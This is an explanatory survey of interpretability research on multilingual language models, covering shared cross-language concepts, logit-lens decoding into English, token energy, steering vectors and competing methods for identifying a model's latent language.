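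Dumas and colleagues averaged a concept's hidden states over several languages to distinguish the two explanations. Suppose hidden states have three entries, where the first two represent the concept and the third represents the language. If *Buch* is at (2, 1, 3) and Spanish *libro* is at (2, 1, −3), their average is (2, 1, 0), which leaves the concept intact. But if the model stored the two words in unrelated places, their average might not correspond to any concept.

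The researchers averaged over five source prompts, with words in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and put the result in place of the French word in the target prompt. This made the correct Chinese translation more probable than using a single source language did. The same happened in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages did not help.

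Dumas and colleagues compare the effect to a majority vote. German *Schloss*, for example, can mean a castle or a lock, but Dutch *kasteel* and Spanish *castillo* mean only a castle. Averaging the three should strengthen "castle" relative to "lock".

However, one of the five input languages was Chinese, which was also the target language. The average therefore included the hidden state of the word the model had to produce, which may explain part of the improvement.

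A further experiment is less open to this objection. The model wrote definitions for averaged concepts, and the researchers scored each one by its similarity to reference definitions. The English definitions were about as good as, or better than, those the model wrote when given the word itself, although none of the averaged states came from English words. Averaging across languages again worked slightly better than using a single language.

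This is good evidence that the models can use a concept independently of the language it came from. The evidence is for simple concepts, since the words tested were mostly names of things that can be drawn. Dumas and colleagues did not test words without a close equivalent in other languages, such as German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods. They also leave open whether concepts and languages are entangled in subtler ways. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) concludes from the geometry of language directions that languages are "neither fully independent nor fully entangled" in a model.

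### Training with and without English

Llama 2 learned mostly from English text, so its shared concepts might have developed around English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* by training their own models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They trained a 12-layer and a 4-layer model on each of four mixtures, in which English made up between 20% and 90% of the text and the other four languages split the rest equally. They also trained a 12-layer model on only the other four languages.

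They then trained cross-layer transcoders on equal amounts of text in each language and scored every feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the five languages. The score is the entropy of that distribution, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A feature active only in German scores 0, one equally active in German and French but in no other language scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five languages scores 1.

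In the 12-layer models, the average score rose in the middle layers and fell towards the output, whatever the share of English. The model trained without English showed the same pattern, peaking at layers 5 and 6, so English is not necessary for a shared middle region.

Harrasse and colleagues' further claim that this region is an architectural property is too strong, because the pattern did not appear in the 4-layer models. The training data also affected the overlap between English features and those of other languages, which grew from 77% to 84% as the share of English increased. A high score doesn't mean that a feature represents a concept, since one that responds to full stops would also be active in all five languages.

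Attribution graphs for individual sentences give more direct evidence about meaning. When the model was predicting a content word, such as the name of the last of the four seasons, the graphs contained groups of multilingual features in the middle layers. The graphs for determiners such as "the" were largely specific to one language.

Harrasse and colleagues found a few features in the last layers that were active on at least half of all tokens in a particular language. Replacing one language's features with another's made words in the new language much more likely, but usually did not produce the right word without further changes. In the models where English dominated, it had fewer of these features than other languages did, which supports the view that it acts as a default.

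Although the models shared concepts across languages, they did worse in Arabic, partly because the tokenizer often split Arabic words into small fragments that the first few layers had to reassemble. When Harrasse and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Arabic, Chinese or German, the features in the last layers changed most, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in turning shared concepts into words. Their own models had at most 178 million parameters, but they found a similar middle region in Llama-3.2-1B.

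### Neurons that every language needs

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, compared 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families in English, Chinese, Thai, French, German and Swahili. A neuron in this study is one row or column of a weight matrix. It counts as related to a language if setting it to zero changes the model's output vector by more than a fixed amount for every test sentence in that language. *Shared* neurons are related to all six languages, while a given language's *exclusive* neurons are related to it but not to all six.

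Each group made up very roughly 0.3% of a model's neurons. Switching off either group badly damaged the model's ability to predict text, while switching off the same number of random neurons hardly affected it.

In later generations of the same model family, the ratio of shared to exclusive neurons rose along with performance on multilingual tests. The average correlation between the two within groups of similar models was 0.92, but some of these groups contained just three models.

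The shared neurons also became more important. Chen and colleagues switched off each group of neurons and divided the resulting rise in perplexity by the number of neurons in the group. In early models, such as LLaMA-1-7B, the rise per neuron was about the same for both groups. In the Qwen2.5 models, it was often several orders of magnitude greater for shared neurons.

Chen and colleagues interpret this as the emergence of abstract thought, but their measure can't show that. It would also count a neuron as shared if the model needs it to process any text at all, for example to keep hidden states within a normal range. The exclusive group is broader than its name suggests, since it includes neurons that matter in five of the six languages.

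They also used the two groups to decide which neurons to train further. They expected shared neurons in the most multilingual models to have little left to learn. In Llama-3.1-8B, training the exclusive neurons on general text raised accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test by 1.7 points, while training the shared ones raised it by 0.1. But the much weaker Llama-3.2-1B also gained more on maths problems from training the exclusive neurons (4.2 points) than the shared ones (3.1 points), so the results do not clearly separate weak models from strong ones.

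### Swapping features between languages

A feature may be active in two languages without serving the same function in both. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) looked for features involved in translation in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, using four combinations of prompt, source and target language. In each model, 22 features recurred in all four combinations. The study treats these features as candidates for causal tests rather than as proof of a common function.

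*Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Bogdanov and Huang, 2026) tested whether features were interchangeable between languages. Five models attempted school maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. The researchers kept only the problems that a model solved in all six languages, and trained sparse autoencoders on the hidden states from its written reasoning.

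The SAEs allowed 128 features to be active at a time. For each problem, Bogdanov and Huang found the features active in both languages of a pair and replaced their activations in one language with those from the other. They then measured how much this changed the next-token probabilities at the end of the reasoning. A small change would suggest that the features have the same function in both languages.

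They also trained a second set of SAEs to give similar features to all the hidden states from the same problem. This made the features more alike across languages in almost every layer, but it often failed to make them more interchangeable:

| Model | Active features shared by two languages | Training states per layer | Layers where the second SAE made swaps less disruptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 122,000 | 0 of 16 |
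| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 252,000 | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 387,000 | 14 of 14 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 59,000 | 7 of 20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 46,000 | 7 of 17 |

Sharing in the ordinary SAEs (the second column) varied widely between models of similar size. Gemma had the most shared features, but swapping them changed its most likely next token in 18% to 63% of cases, depending on the layer. Swaps in Llama changed it in 9% to 18% of cases, but each affected only about six features, compared with more than 100 in Gemma. Given this difference, Gemma's features were not clearly more interchangeable than Llama's.

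About 90% of Gemma's active features were the same even when the two problems were different, so its high percentage does not necessarily reflect shared reasoning either. In all five models, the most consistently shared features tended to mark the end of a sentence or the words that introduce an answer. Still, in most of the control tests, activations from the same problem in another language disrupted the output less than activations from a different problem, so some of the shared features carry information about the particular problem.

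Llama's low percentage also calls for caution, partly because its SAEs learned 12,288 features from about 46,000 hidden states per layer, whereas Brinkmann and colleagues trained theirs on 250 million tokens. The two models with the least sharing also had the least training data for their SAEs. The researchers also compared hidden states at the same number of tokens from the end, where solutions written separately in French and German may be at different steps. Dumas and colleagues compared a single word with its translation, a much closer match, which may be why they found shared concepts in several Llama models.

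The amount of sharing seems to depend on training. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) measured how much more the activated concepts overlapped between English sentences and their Mandarin translations than between mismatched pairs. The difference was close to zero in GPT-2, which was trained mainly on English, and larger in multilingual Llama and Qwen models.

### Language in the middle layers

Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, found that a sentence's language is easy to detect in the middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B, even if concepts there are independent of language. They averaged the hidden states of each of 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament in Spanish, Portuguese and French, then compared each sentence with the average for each language. In the first, eighth and last layers, 98% to 99% of sentences were closest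 to the average for their own language.

They also tested 70 sentences that are correct in both Spanish and Portuguese, such as *Este documento será publicado esta semana* ("This document will be published this week"). In most layers these fell between the two languages, but from the fourth layer onwards they were closer to Spanish. In *CLaS-Bench* (2026), linear probes on a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, identified the language with over 99% accuracy from layer 14 onwards.

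These results show that the middle layers keep some information about the language. This is compatible with shared concepts, because a hidden state can contain both a concept and information about the language. Dumas and colleagues' averaging experiment requires only that the model can still use the concept when the language information changes.

### Concepts in newer models

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* studies concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model than Haiku 3.5. For each token in the vocabulary, it finds a direction that makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later in the text. Abstract concepts appear along these directions in a middle band of layers, and the last layers switch to the word the model is about to produce. The smaller multilingual models show a similar order.

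According to Anthropic's summary, once the concept "France" is active, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When researchers suppressed the whole set of these concept representations, Claude still wrote fluent, grammatical text but did worse at more complex reasoning. Grammar and reasoning about concepts may therefore depend on partly different representations. If so, languages could share the representations for one more fully than those for the other.

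Each direction belongs to a token, so a concept can only show up as a word or part of a word, even if the model represents it independently of language. One concept can also match words in several languages. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) found that when a model processed a music clip with an English prompt, its middle layers matched the words for "music" in English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian. Across 948 clips, the top-ranked word was English in 52.6% of cases and Chinese in 38.5%, although the inputs were in English.

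## Why intermediate states decode into English

When Llama-2 translates the French word *fleur* ("flower") into Chinese, its middle layers decode to the English word "flower", even though the prompt contains no English. Only the last layers switch to the Chinese word 花. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern across many words and several languages. It is the main evidence for the popular claim that such models "think in English". The strength of that evidence depends on how researchers decode a hidden state into a word.

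### The logit lens

A decoder predicts the next token by multiplying its last hidden state by the *unembedding matrix*, *W*_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each token's score, called a *logit*, is the dot product of the hidden state with that token's row. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of these powers.

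Hidden states have the same number of entries in every layer, so the same calculation works on a state *h* from the middle of the model:

*p* = softmax(*W*_U *h*)

This is the *logit lens*, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. (In practice, researchers first rescale *h* as the model does before its output layer.) It shows roughly what the model would predict if the remaining layers did nothing. The model never makes this calculation itself, and its training doesn't require middle-layer states to decode into sensible words, so it is a little surprising that they do.

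### From *fleur* to 花

Wendler and colleagues studied Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The training text was 89.7% English, 0.17% German and 0.13% Chinese. Chinese still amounted to 2.6 billion tokens because the whole training set had two trillion.

Many tokens don't belong to a single language. "An", for example, is common in English, French and German. The researchers therefore needed prompts with one obvious next word that clearly belonged to one language, and they used three tasks:

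- **Translation.** The prompt gives four French words with their Chinese translations, then *fleur* and an opening quotation mark.
- **Repetition.** The format is the same, but the model only has to repeat a Chinese word.
- **Filling a gap.** The prompt describes something in Chinese, such as an object often given as a gift and found in gardens, and the model has to name it.

For Chinese, they chose 139 words that are a single token in both Chinese and English, so they could read the probabilities of 花 and "flower" directly from the logit lens at each layer. They repeated the tests in German, French and Russian, leaving out words that begin with the same token as their English translation.

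In the translation and gap-filling tasks, neither word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. English then rose sharply and declined again, and Chinese overtook it near the end. In the 70-billion-parameter model, which has 80 layers, the translation task went through three phases:

| Layers | Prediction from the logit lens | Leading language | Token energy |
|---|---|---|---|
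| 1–40 | Almost uniform over the vocabulary | None | About 20% |
| 41–70 | Concentrated on a few tokens | English | About 20% |
| 71–80 | Concentrated on a few tokens | Chinese | Rises to about 30% |

(The last column measures how much of the hidden state the output layer can use, as explained below.)

English was less dominant when the model only repeated a word. In Chinese, the probability of the correct word rose alongside that of the English word, or even faster. Wendler and colleagues suggest that this is because all their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. When the vocabulary has a token for the whole word, the model may rely less on English as an intermediate step.

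Mistral-7B, a model from another family, gave the same results. Estonian, which has very little training text, followed the usual pattern in translation. In the gap-filling task, the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 never found the right Estonian word, so that task can't show what usually precedes a correct answer.

### A concept axis and a language axis

One explanation for these results is that Llama-2 translates *fleur* into English and then translates "flower" into Chinese. Another is that the middle layers represent the concept of a flower in a form not tied to any language, and that this representation lies closer to the English word than to the Chinese one.

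A small example shows how the second explanation could work. Suppose hidden states have two entries. The first measures how strongly the state represents the concept "flower". The second represents language, and is positive for English and negative for Chinese. Let the unembedding matrix's row be (1, 0.2) for the token "flower" and (0.8, −1) for the token 花.

A state at (5, 0) has no language component. Its score for "flower" is 5 × 1 = 5, and its score for 花 is 5 × 0.8 = 4. If these are the only two words, the probability of "flower" is *e*⁵ / (*e*⁵ + *e*⁴), or 73%. The English word is more likely because it has the larger concept component.

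| State | Score for "flower" | Score for 花 | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 5 | 4 | 73% | 27% |
| (5, −2) | 4.6 | 6 | 20% | 80% |
| (20, 0) | 20 | 16 | 98% | 2% |
| (5, 3) | 5.6 | 1 | 99% | 1% |

If later layers move the state from (5, 0) to (5, −2), the prediction changes from English to Chinese while the concept stays the same. The logit lens would show "flower" and then 花, even though the model never represented the English word itself.

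The last two rows show that a high probability for English isn't enough to tell whether a state itself leans towards English. The lens gives almost the same result for the state at (20, 0), which represents the concept strongly and has no language component, and the state at (5, 3), which does lean towards English.

The result also depends on the output words' vectors. If 花 were at (1, −0.2) and "flower" at (0.8, 1), the state at (5, 0) would give 花 a probability of 73%. The same hidden state can therefore decode into a different language if the output vectors change.

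### Token energy

Wendler and colleagues drew a similar picture, with one axis for concepts, one for language and a third for everything else, such as the context. The third axis matters because the logit lens can't detect it. In the example, a state at (5, 0, 10) would have the same scores as (5, 0), since neither word has a component along the third axis. (Rescaling the state would shrink both scores, but "flower" would still lead.)

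To estimate how much of a real hidden state is invisible in this way, they measured its *token energy*. They averaged the squared cosine between the state and each token's row in the unembedding matrix, divided this by the same average for pairs of tokens, and took the square root. A state that points in a typical token's direction has an energy of about 100%, and one perpendicular to all the tokens has zero.

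In the 70-billion-parameter model, token energy stayed at about 20% until layer 70, then rose to about 30% just as Chinese replaced English. Most of what the middle layers contain is therefore irrelevant to the immediate choice of a word, though later layers may still use it.

Wendler and colleagues conclude that the middle layers work with concepts biased towards English. They suggest that the model's heavy exposure to English gave English words a stronger concept component. On this reading, English is a pivot "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense".

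The low energy is good evidence against the simplest translation account, in which Llama-2 finishes predicting "flower" and then translates it. If it did, the middle-layer state should look more like a last-layer state. But a state with a real English component, such as (5, 3, 10), would also have low energy. The measurements fit a neutral concept space well, but they don't rule out one in which English is partly built into the concepts.

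### Content words and function words

Single-word answers are a narrow test, since models usually write whole sentences. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) applied the logit lens to four models as they wrote in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, it used the French words for "water", "lake" and "sun". All three appeared in English in earlier layers, but *du* and *le* did not.

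Each model wrote 720 sentences. For every word, the researchers asked GPT-4o whether the words decoded from the earlier layers included an English translation or close synonym, and they checked 100 of its answers by hand. In Mandarin, the share of words that first appeared in English was 71% for Gemma-2-27B, 69% for Mixtral-8x22B, 55% for Llama-3.1-70B and 41% for Aya-23-35B.

Schut and colleagues suggest that training on more languages or having more parameters makes a model rely less on English in its intermediate states. Aya-23, the most multilingual of the four models, fits the first explanation but not the second, since it has half as many parameters as Llama-3.1-70B.

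Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but in Aya and Llama, prepositions, determiners and conjunctions rarely did. For instance, Llama wrote the Dutch conjunction *en* without first predicting "and". If these models wrote English sentences internally and then translated them, these function words should appear in English too.

This result is compatible with the grammatical features that Brinkmann and colleagues found to be shared between languages. The logit lens can only return words, and a feature for plural number isn't an English word. A model could produce *le* using grammatical features that serve many languages without ever predicting "the".

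These percentages are somewhat imprecise. Some words are spelled the same in both languages, such as *water* in Dutch and English, so it is impossible to tell which language the decoded word belongs to. The count also includes a word if its English equivalent appears in any decoded layer, whether or not later layers rely on it.

### Models trained mainly on other languages

If English leads because of the training text, another language should lead in a model trained mostly on that language. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, tested this with three models of 13 billion parameters each. They used the same kinds of task as Wendler and colleagues, with 166 words in English, French, Japanese and Chinese. Since many of these words need several tokens, they multiplied the probabilities of the tokens in sequence. The table shows which languages the middle layers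 favoured:

| Model | Training text | Answer in Japanese | Answer in French | Answer in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 89.7% English, 0.1% Japanese | English | English | English |
| Swallow | Llama-2, trained further on text that was 90% Japanese | English and Japanese | Both, mainly English | Both, mainly English |
| LLM-jp | 50% English, 50% Japanese | Japanese | Mainly English | Mainly Japanese |

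English is therefore not special. Nor does a model need one fixed default language, since LLM-jp's middle layers favoured Japanese before a Chinese answer and English before a French one. Japanese and Chinese share many characters, while English and French share much of their vocabulary. The middle layers may already contain some information about the output language, which would make words from similar languages more likely. Dumas and colleagues' experiments, where copying a hidden state could change the output language before it changed the concept, are consistent with this.

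Zhong and colleagues looked for signs that the favoured language also affects answers. They asked the models in Japanese which month Japan's school year starts in. The answer is April, but Llama-2's middle layers favoured September, when American schools usually start, and April appeared only in later layers. Swallow's middle layers showed the wrong answer once, and LLM-jp's never did.

This example comes from a very small set of questions. Translation into English alone can't explain it, because a correct translation would still ask about Japan. More likely, the model strongly associates school years with September because most of its training text links the two. The middle layers seem to reflect what English speakers usually write about, as well as the words they use.

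In another experiment, Zhong and colleagues took 30 English-Japanese word pairs and calculated the average change in Swallow's hidden states between layers 26 and 40. Adding this average change to a state at layer 26 changed the decoded word from English to its Japanese equivalent. The change was concentrated in a small number of the 5,120 entries, much like moving from (5, 0) to (5, −2) in the two-axis example. This result suggests that language and meaning are at least partly separate in Swallow, although 30 common words are a small sample.

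### The semantic hub hypothesis

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general explanation for these results. It suggests that a model represents inputs with similar meanings in similar ways, whether they are text in different languages, computer code, images or sound. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that one area of the brain combines information about a concept from different senses. The hypothesis also holds that words from the model's dominant language lie close to these shared representations, so the logit lens finds those words.

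The researchers tested these claims separately. To test for shared representations, they compared the hidden states of 5,260 English sentences with those of their Chinese translations. In Llama-2, Llama-3, the mainly Chinese model Baichuan-2 and the multilingual model BLOOM, translated pairs had more similar hidden states than mismatched pairs, especially in the middle layers.

The logit lens gave different results for these models. When Llama-3 processed Chinese Wikipedia text, its states from about layer 17 to layer 31 were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word itself. In Baichuan-2, the middle layers were closer to Chinese even when the text was English. In BLOOM, whose training text was more evenly balanced across languages, the states weren't clearly closer to any one language, and the nearest tokens were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning.

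BLOOM is the most informative case, because it shows that a model can represent translations similarly without its middle layers decoding into any particular language. Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026), in *LINGUAMAP*, found the same contrast with exam questions in five languages other than English. In Qwen-3-32B, English led until about layer 55. In BLOOM, the probability of English stayed below 10%, yet its middle layers represented the English and non-English versions of a question very similarly. (They did not subtract the similarity of unrelated questions, so Wu and colleagues' comparison is the more reliable one.)

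Tamo and colleagues also showed that much of the choice of output language happens in the model's late layers. When the instructions were in English and the question was in another language, Qwen answered in the language of the question only 8% of the time. Training just its last two layers raised this to more than 99%, while the similarity between languages in the middle layers hardly changed.

Intermediate states also tend to decode into English when the input is not in a human language. For example, after the last comma in a Python list that begins "[1.0, 2.0,", Llama-2's middle layers often raised the probability of "and", which is how an English speaker might continue a list, before the last layers predicted the next item. The "and" can't be a translation in the ordinary sense, since Python has no word there with that meaning, but a state that represents "another item follows" would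 be enough to make "and" likely.

### Steering through English

Everything the logit lens shows in the middle layers could be a by-product that the model never uses, so Wu and colleagues tested whether vectors from English words change a model's output in other languages.

They had Llama-3 continue 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese texts. Each time, they added a multiple of the difference between the model's hidden states for the English words "good" and "bad", which should make the continuation more positive. They compared this with vectors made from the corresponding Spanish or Chinese words. The English vectors changed the sentiment about as well as those did, with little loss of fluency.

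Wu and colleagues also used English words to change arithmetic and code. Given "4=1+", Llama normally continues with 3. Adding a vector made from English number words led it to write "2+1" instead, in more than 90% of 846 sums at the best setting. They see the extra "+1" as a sign that the vector affected the model's reasoning. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because once the model has written "4=1+2", it may add "+1" simply by reading its own output. Still, a vector made from English words changed a digit, so the words and digits must share some representation. In Python, a vector for "start" minus "end" made Llama-2 add a starting value to up to 67% of function calls that originally had only an end value.

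Schut and colleagues used vectors to make the models write about a given topic, such as animals, and found that English vectors worked better than those from the output language itself. They counted an attempt as successful if the sentence was coherent and contained the target word. They argue that vectors from all languages should work equally well if the concept space is universal, so the advantage of English suggests that the models choose topics in an English-centred space.

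That conclusion doesn't necessarily follow. A steering vector is the difference between two sets of states in one language, so most of the language component should cancel out. An English vector would then push mainly along the concept axis, which would work in any language. English vectors might work better because the models represent English text more accurately. In Mixtral, the target words also averaged 1.3 tokens in English and 3.5 in Mandarin, which could make the Mandarin vectors less precise.

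Schut and colleagues also mixed the hidden states for "the capital of Canada is" in English and another language. The models usually gave the right capital, but tended to answer in English. They take this as further evidence of an English-centred space. The two-axis example offers another explanation. An equal mixture of an English state at (5, 2) and a Chinese state at (5, −2) is (5, 0), which has no language component but still gives English a 73% probability.

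Qian and Scherrer provide the strongest causal evidence for an English default in *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026). They found sentences that a model translated well in one language pair and badly in another, then copied the last token's hidden state from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. For comparison, they also copied in the state from a different sentence and an average over many sentences.

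In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, copying a state from a translation into English began to switch the output to English at layers 15 and 16. It didn't matter which sentence the state came from, so the state carried a signal for English but not yet the content. From layer 17, the state from the matching sentence worked better than states from other sentences, so it now carried some of the content. The model selected a specific language other than English only at about layer 24. Qian and Scherrer found the same order in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, at different layers.

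The switch at layer 16 is unsurprising, because the copied state came from a prompt that asked for English. The evidence that the model defaults to English is that English was available much earlier than other languages. However, some tests with other languages required the model to choose between close relatives, such as Norwegian and Swedish, and that choice may take longer. The English signal behaved like a single direction in the hidden state, but no set of sparse autoencoder features reproduced its effect.

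### Three methods on the same hidden states

Most of the evidence for English in the middle layers relies on the logit lens. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) tests whether other methods find the same *latent language*, the language most closely associated with an intermediate state. It compares three methods on the same hidden states in up to 12 models and 27 languages.

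The *tuned lens* is a version of the logit lens that allows for differences between layers. For each layer, it learns a matrix *A* and a vector *b* that turn the hidden state into an estimate of the last layer's state, and then applies the output layer:

*p* = softmax(*W*_U (*A h* + *b*))

Wendler and colleagues had deliberately avoided the tuned lens. If the model is about to write Chinese, the lens is trained to predict Chinese, even from a state that is closer to English.

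The third method is a *geometric classifier*, which does not use the output layer. It models the hidden states from each language's text as a Gaussian distribution, a cloud with a centre and a spread along each axis. To classify a new state, it calculates how likely each cloud is to produce that state, then divides each result by the total for all the languages. Bayazit and colleagues fitted a separate classifier for each layer, using up to 100 texts per language.

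In the two-axis example, these methods can give different results without any of them being wrong. Suppose a state is at (5, −0.5), which leans slightly towards Chinese, and the remaining layers usually multiply the language component by four. Suppose also that English text at this layer is centred at (5, 1) and Chinese text at (5, −1), with a spread of 1 in every direction.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
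|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Scores of 4.9 for "flower" and 4.5 for 花 | English, 60% |
| Tuned lens | Changes the state to (5, −2), then applies the output layer | Chinese, 80% |
| Geometric classifier | Distance of 1.5 from the English centre and 0.5 from the Chinese | Chinese, 73% |

The methods' results differed in similar ways on real models. In one test, Bayazit and colleagues gave the models exam questions in ten languages other than English, used each lens to generate short continuations from the middle layers, and identified the language with a separate program. The logit lens leaned most towards English. The tuned lens and the geometric classifier gave more weight to the language of the question. The classifier gave much less weight to English than the logit lens did, especially between the middle of the model and three quarters of the way through. This gap was largest in moderately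 multilingual models such as Llama-3.1.

How strongly intermediate states decode into English depends on the model as well as the method. In translations between languages other than English, English words competed strongly with target-language words in Llama-2-7B. They competed less in Aya-23-8B and least in Apertus-8B, a highly multilingual model in which target-language words also became prominent in earlier layers. All three results come from the logit lens, so a change of method can't explain the difference.

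The English bias in some models is more than an effect of the output layer, because it also appears with the geometric classifier. In a stretch of Aya-23's layers, the classifier often assigned text in other languages to English. It assigned Llama-2's states partly to English and partly to other languages. In Apertus, when the classifier chose a language other than the text's, it almost never chose English.

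Bayazit and colleagues also followed the models Apertus and OLMo-2 through training, from about 210 billion to 4 trillion tokens. Throughout, the logit lens and the classifier usually gave different results for the leading language. Further training to follow instructions, which often relies heavily on English examples, made little difference to these findings.

Bayazit and colleagues say they cannot determine which method, if any, best reflects what the model is doing, because nobody can observe a latent language directly. Each method also has its own bias. The logit lens favours languages whose words are close to the shared concepts, and the tuned lens favours the language the model is about to write. The classifier was trained on states labelled with the input language, so it tends to find traces of the input. Bayazit and colleagues did not intervene on the hidden states, an experiment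 that could have shown whether any of these signals affects the output.

### The case for and against "thinking in English"

The evidence is mostly against the idea that a model translates its input into English, works out an answer and translates it back. Function words often don't pass through English, and the middle layers contain a lot of information unrelated to the choice of an English word. Dumas and colleagues combined representations of a concept from several languages other than English, and the model still produced the right word. Harrasse and colleagues found features shared between languages in the middle layers of a model they had trained without English.

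It could also mean that a model's concepts developed mainly from English text and still reflect it. The evidence for this is much stronger, at least for models trained mostly on English. English words appear first in the logit lens, vectors from English text steer output in other languages at least as well as vectors from those languages do, and copied states can switch the output to English before they can transfer the content. Lindsey and colleagues also found that shared features in Claude 3.5 Haiku promote English words most directly. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that in models trained to reason at length, internal predictions develop in much the same way in every language and broadly match those in English.

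Some of this evidence would look the same if the concepts were neutral and English words were merely the closest to them. In that case, the bias would be in how the model turns concepts into words. The Japanese school year example suggests that the bias also affects the concepts, since Llama-2's middle layers favoured an American answer as well as an English word. But one example can't show how common this effect is.

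Chen and colleagues point out that recent models sometimes do better in another language than in English, which they consider a challenge to the idea that models think in English. This is only weak evidence against that idea, because a model could use English-centred concepts for every language and still do better in another language on some tasks, for example if its training text covered the topic better in that language.

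Distinctions that English lacks would make a better test. French has two verbs for "know", *savoir* for facts and *connaître* for people and places, and German similarly has *wissen* and *kennen*. A model that reduced *savoir* to the English word "know" would lose the information it needs to choose *wissen*, unless it recovered that information from the context. If the model kept the two meanings apart, the logit lens might still show "know" for both, because English has no closer word. Wendler and colleagues chose words with simple English equivalents, which made the language of each answer easy to identify but made such differences unlikely to appear.
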